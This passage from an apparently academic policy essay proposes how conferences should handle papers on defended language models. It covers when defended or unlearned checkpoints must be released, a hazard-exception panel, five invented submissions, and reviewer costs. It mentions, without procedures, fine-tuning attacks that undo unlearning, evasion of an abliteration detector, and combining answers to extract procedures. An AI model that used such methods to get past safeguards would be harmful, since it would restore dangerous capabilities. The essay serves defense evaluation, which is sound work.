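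One weak point of the test is that it depends on the original model still being available when the panel decides. Copies of a popular model survive even if its developer withdraws it, but an obscure model could disappear, leaving the unlearned version as the main source of the knowledge.

The panel also has to check whether a defended model is worse than the original in some other respect, as the first TAR checkpoint was when it complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests. It should assess datasets and attack code separately. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes a detector for models without refusals and a new way to evade it. The paper withholds the evading models and doesn't excuse the new recipe on the grounds that ordinary abliteration is already common. A panel should be equally strict, because the spread of one kind of attack doesn't make a different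 one harmless.

Small additions can also add up. If the panel allows any release that adds up to three points, and compares each new release with the last one, five papers could raise the public level by 15 points without any of them failing the test. The panel could prevent this by fixing the comparison model for a year and counting all the conference's releases against it. It could do little about company releases, which raise the public level whether or not a conference approves.

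Finally, h is an estimate, because the panel sees the score reached by known attacks and a better attack could raise it. For an unlearned model, it is safest to assume that the unlearning fails completely and use the score from before it.

### Calling a tamper-resistant model too dangerous to release

Authors who ask for an exception may weaken their own paper. Suppose they claim that an attacker who has the weights cannot raise the harmful score above 35%, but refuse to release the weights because an attacker might recover dangerous knowledge from them. If the claim is true, it is hard to see why releasing the weights would be dangerous.

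The two statements can be reconciled in at least three ways. The authors may fear attackers with a larger budget, who could fine-tune for 5,000 steps instead of 500. The model may be dangerous in some other way, such as being good at hacking when the safeguard covers only biology. Or the authors may be fairly sure of the defense but unwilling to rely on it. A team that is 95% confident can reasonably keep a model private if being wrong could give people permanent access to a weapon recipe.

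Each of these is a respectable reason, but the paper should tell readers about it. A safeguard that is too weak for the attackers its authors expect is not yet ready for open models. If the authors are only 95% sure of a defense, readers who see only a table of failed attacks will probably be too confident in it. Uncertainty about a defense is also a good reason to have an outsider test it.

The argument doesn't apply to claims about hosted models. A company can consistently say that its chatbot resists text prompts and that the weights would be dangerous if malicious users had them, because the first claim doesn't cover people who have the weights. The RMU paper focuses mainly on hosted models, so withholding the weights would not have contradicted it.

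Whether an unlearning paper qualifies for the hazard exception depends on what it claims. Authors who claim only that the model no longer shows the knowledge when prompted can still withhold the checkpoint out of concern for what remains in the weights. But if they claim that the knowledge is gone, withholding the checkpoint because of that knowledge casts doubt on their claim.

An author who makes a modest claim for a defense and reports how often it fails can call the defended model hazardous without contradiction. Russinovich, for example, says only that his defense makes stolen answers unreliable, and reports that an attacker who combined 64 answers from one defended model got a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test requests.

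### Five invented submissions

Suppose five teams submit defense papers to a conference with this rule and all of them ask to keep their models private.

| Paper | Model | Claim | Reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Defended copy of Llama 3 8B | With up to 1,000 text prompts per request, attackers succeed on at most 5% of harmful requests | Attackers could study the defense |
| Unlearning | Unlearned copy of Llama 3 8B | No fine-tuning of up to 500 steps raises the biology score above 35% | Some knowledge might remain |
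| Added knowledge | Public model trained on virology protocols, then unlearned | No fine-tuning of up to 500 steps recovers the protocols | The protocols are dangerous |
| Company | Hosted chatbot | At most 2% of harmful requests succeed through text prompts | Trade secrets |
| Frontier | Unreleased model, stronger in biology than any public one | No fine-tuning of up to 5,000 steps raises the biology score above 35% | Weapons knowledge |

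The *jailbreak* team has to release its model, because the original, Llama 3 8B, is already public, and so are versions of it without refusals. The possibility that attackers will study the defense doesn't justify an exception, since it applies to every published defense. The area chair can settle this without the panel by confirming that Llama 3 8B is still available. Query access would match the claim, but publishing the weights costs the team less than running a server and lets checkers use them to search for effective text prompts. An attack that inserts embeddings directly would not count against this claim.

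The *unlearning* team from the earlier example withheld its checkpoint, its 1,000 questions and its biology texts. The team has to release the checkpoint, because it adds nothing to the public original. The questions and texts might contain details that are hard to find elsewhere, so the team could keep them private if the panel agrees. But its main result cannot then rest on secret questions. The team would also test the model on the public WMDP questions and base its claim of resistance on those. It could publish a hash of the private set and let an outside tester run the questions.

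The *added knowledge* paper has a much better case. Its authors trained a public model on the protocols so that they would know exactly what it had to forget, and they used the original, without that training, as a control. Suppose the original scores 40% on questions about the protocols, the trained version 85% and the unlearned version 27%. If an attack completely undid the unlearning, the attacker's model would score 45 points higher than the public one.

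The panel would first ask where the protocols came from. If they are in ordinary journals, an attacker could fine-tune the public model on the same articles, so releasing the team's model would mainly save the attacker time. If they are unpublished, the panel should grant the exception. It should also ask why the team needed real protocols, since Deeb and Roger used random names and birthdays, which are harmless and provide the same kind of control. The team could repeat its experiment with invented facts, release that model and base its main claim on it. The virology result could stay in the paper as a supplement with the narrower wording.

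The *company* does not need a hazard exception, and trade secrets would not qualify it for one. Its claim is about text prompts, so it can satisfy the rule by providing query access. It would have to keep the dated version online for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and promise not to ban researchers for attacking that version. It would also have to disclose any separate filter.

If the company claimed tamper resistance instead, query access would not be enough. The company could let researchers fine-tune the model on its servers, or apply the defense to a public model and release that. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, used public models this way. With the second option, the company would claim tamper resistance in its abstract only for the public model.

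The *frontier* paper is the hardest case. Suppose its model scored 90% on the biology questions before the defense was applied, and the best public model scores 75%. If the defense fails, attackers get a model that scores up to 15 points higher than any public one. The practical gain may be larger, because a model that is somewhat better at answering questions may be much better at planning an experiment. This risk rules out public release, an open gate, and copies for the reviewers.

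That leaves an outside tester, with a server that lets approved researchers run any fine-tuning and returns only scores. Until that testing is done, the company may report only that its own attacks failed. It would also have to explain why it doesn't trust a defense that supposedly holds for 5,000 steps. Applying the defense to a smaller public model and releasing the result would show whether the method works at all, but not that this model is safe.

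The exception may not last long. Russinovich writes that the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 approach the strongest proprietary systems. If a public model reached 90% within the year, the company would lose its hazard argument and would have to offer more access or keep the narrower wording permanently.

### Whether reviewers have the time and expertise

A rule requiring every reviewer of a defense paper to run fine-tuning attacks would fail in its first year. Most reviewers have never attacked a defended model, and they have little time to learn. NeurIPS (2026) gave reviewers from May 29 to June 25 to review several papers each.

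The rule's main purpose is to make the model available to people who will attack it later, so reviewers don't need to attack it themselves. During the review, somebody only has to confirm that the checkpoint loads and produces the reported score, which a program could do. If a reviewer doubts the result, the program chairs can ask a specialist, since NeurIPS already lets them seek additional reviews after the authors' first response.

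A conference that wanted a real test before publication could run it after acceptance. The NeurIPS calendar leaves 43 days between decisions on September 24 and final versions on November 6 (NeurIPS, 2026). Nobody has counted how many submissions make defense claims. If 1% of the 21,575 submissions in 2025 did, that would be about 216 papers, of which about 53 would be accepted at that year's rate of roughly 25%. In the earlier example, fifty attacks on a model of ordinary research size cost about 30 Canadian dollars, so the computing for all 53 papers would cost around 1,600 Canadian dollars. Staff would cost far more. If a specialist needed two working days for each paper, the tests would take 106 working days, or four people for most of the six weeks.

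The exception panel would have less work but also less time. If a tenth of the 216 papers asked for an exception and two members read each request, the panel would make about 44 assessments. It would need nine members if each did five, the most that NeurIPS asks of its ethics reviewers. They would have to rule on the requests after the paper deadline on May 6 and before reviewing starts on May 29, so that reviewers know what access to expect.

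The existing ethics reviewers could not simply take this over. They can only advise, and in 2026 NeurIPS scheduled their main period for July 6 to 20, after the ordinary reviews were due and overlapping with ICML in the first week. Judging a claim about viruses also takes different knowledge from judging consent forms, so the panel would need specialists in biosecurity and computer security, as well as people who have broken defenses.

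### Anonymity, hosting and company research

A request for an exception can reveal who wrote the paper, as can any paper on a company's unreleased model. The panel could see the authors' names and give reviewers only its decision. But even the decision would be a strong hint about who the authors are, so these papers may need single-blind review.

The panel members' own interests are a more serious problem. NeurIPS treats people as having a conflict if they recently shared an employer or wrote a paper together, or if they have a close personal relationship. Working for a competitor is not on the list, though members can declare other conflicts themselves. A member from a rival company might want to force a release, or might favor generous exceptions that their own company could use next year. The conference should exclude employees of competing developers from these decisions, even though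 that would rule out many of the best attackers.

Hosting costs almost nothing for most papers, since public platforms accept models of ordinary research size. But Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 2 bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes, more than five times the limit of any platform that NeurIPS lists for datasets. If researchers defended a model of that size with a low-rank adapter, they could publish only the adapter. Otherwise they would need to arrange storage, and the conference might accept a smaller defended model as the basis for the main claim.

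The server for outside testing would be expensive. Hicsonmez and colleagues considered a similar independent server, which would run authors' private code and models and report the results. They concluded that the cost of hosting, securing and maintaining it made it unlikely to be feasible soon. However, their server would have had to handle papers on every subject, while one for hazardous defenses might handle a handful a year. The companies that want the exception could pay for it, as long as they had no say in who used it. An endowment like the one at IBBIS could also fund it. Until such a server exists, the narrower wording would be the only option for papers like the frontier one.

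Companies might respond by publishing on their own websites, where no reviewer would question them. That would be a loss, because some of the most useful safety research concerns models that only companies have. But under the rule, a company can get a paper accepted without releasing anything, provided that it claims no more than its evidence shows. Keita and Homan answer the same objection similarly, by letting companies submit a minimal record that leaves out their hardware and infrastructure. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe the usual compromise for company papers as releasing the trained weights and the code to run them, possibly under a binding license, while keeping the training code private. The weights and the code to run them are most of what a checker needs to test a defense claim.

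### Routine exceptions and irreversible releases

Exceptions could become routine. Authors have a reason to request them, since other researchers can't break a model they can't get, and a busy panel may find it easier to accept a plausible claim of danger than to dispute it. USENIX Security's badge counts don't cover refusals, so we have no evidence from practice of how often a conference would reject a request.

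Three features of the rule work against this. The comparison with a named public model settles the most common case with little judgment. Authors who get an exception must use the narrower wording, so they give up the claim that would attract the most attention. The panel also publishes its reasons, in line with the existing practice of posting reviews of accepted papers. The conference should also publish the number of requests and refusals each year. If the panel approved nearly all requests from authors who had defended public models, everyone could see that it was not applying the test.

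Releasing a dangerous model would be a worse mistake than withholding a harmless one, which the panel could correct a year later. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that once weights are public, nobody can recall the copies or ensure they receive safety updates. When the panel is seriously unsure, it should therefore choose the outside tester over release, even if that delays the re-tests.

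This caution matters little for defended copies of public models, because the developer already took the irreversible step by releasing the original. It matters for the added-knowledge and frontier papers, where the conference's requirement could put something new into circulation. For these, the panel should assume that the defense will fail, whatever the paper reports. The release is supposed to test the defense, so the panel shouldn't rely on the defense to justify the release, though the authors may object that this treats their result as worthless.
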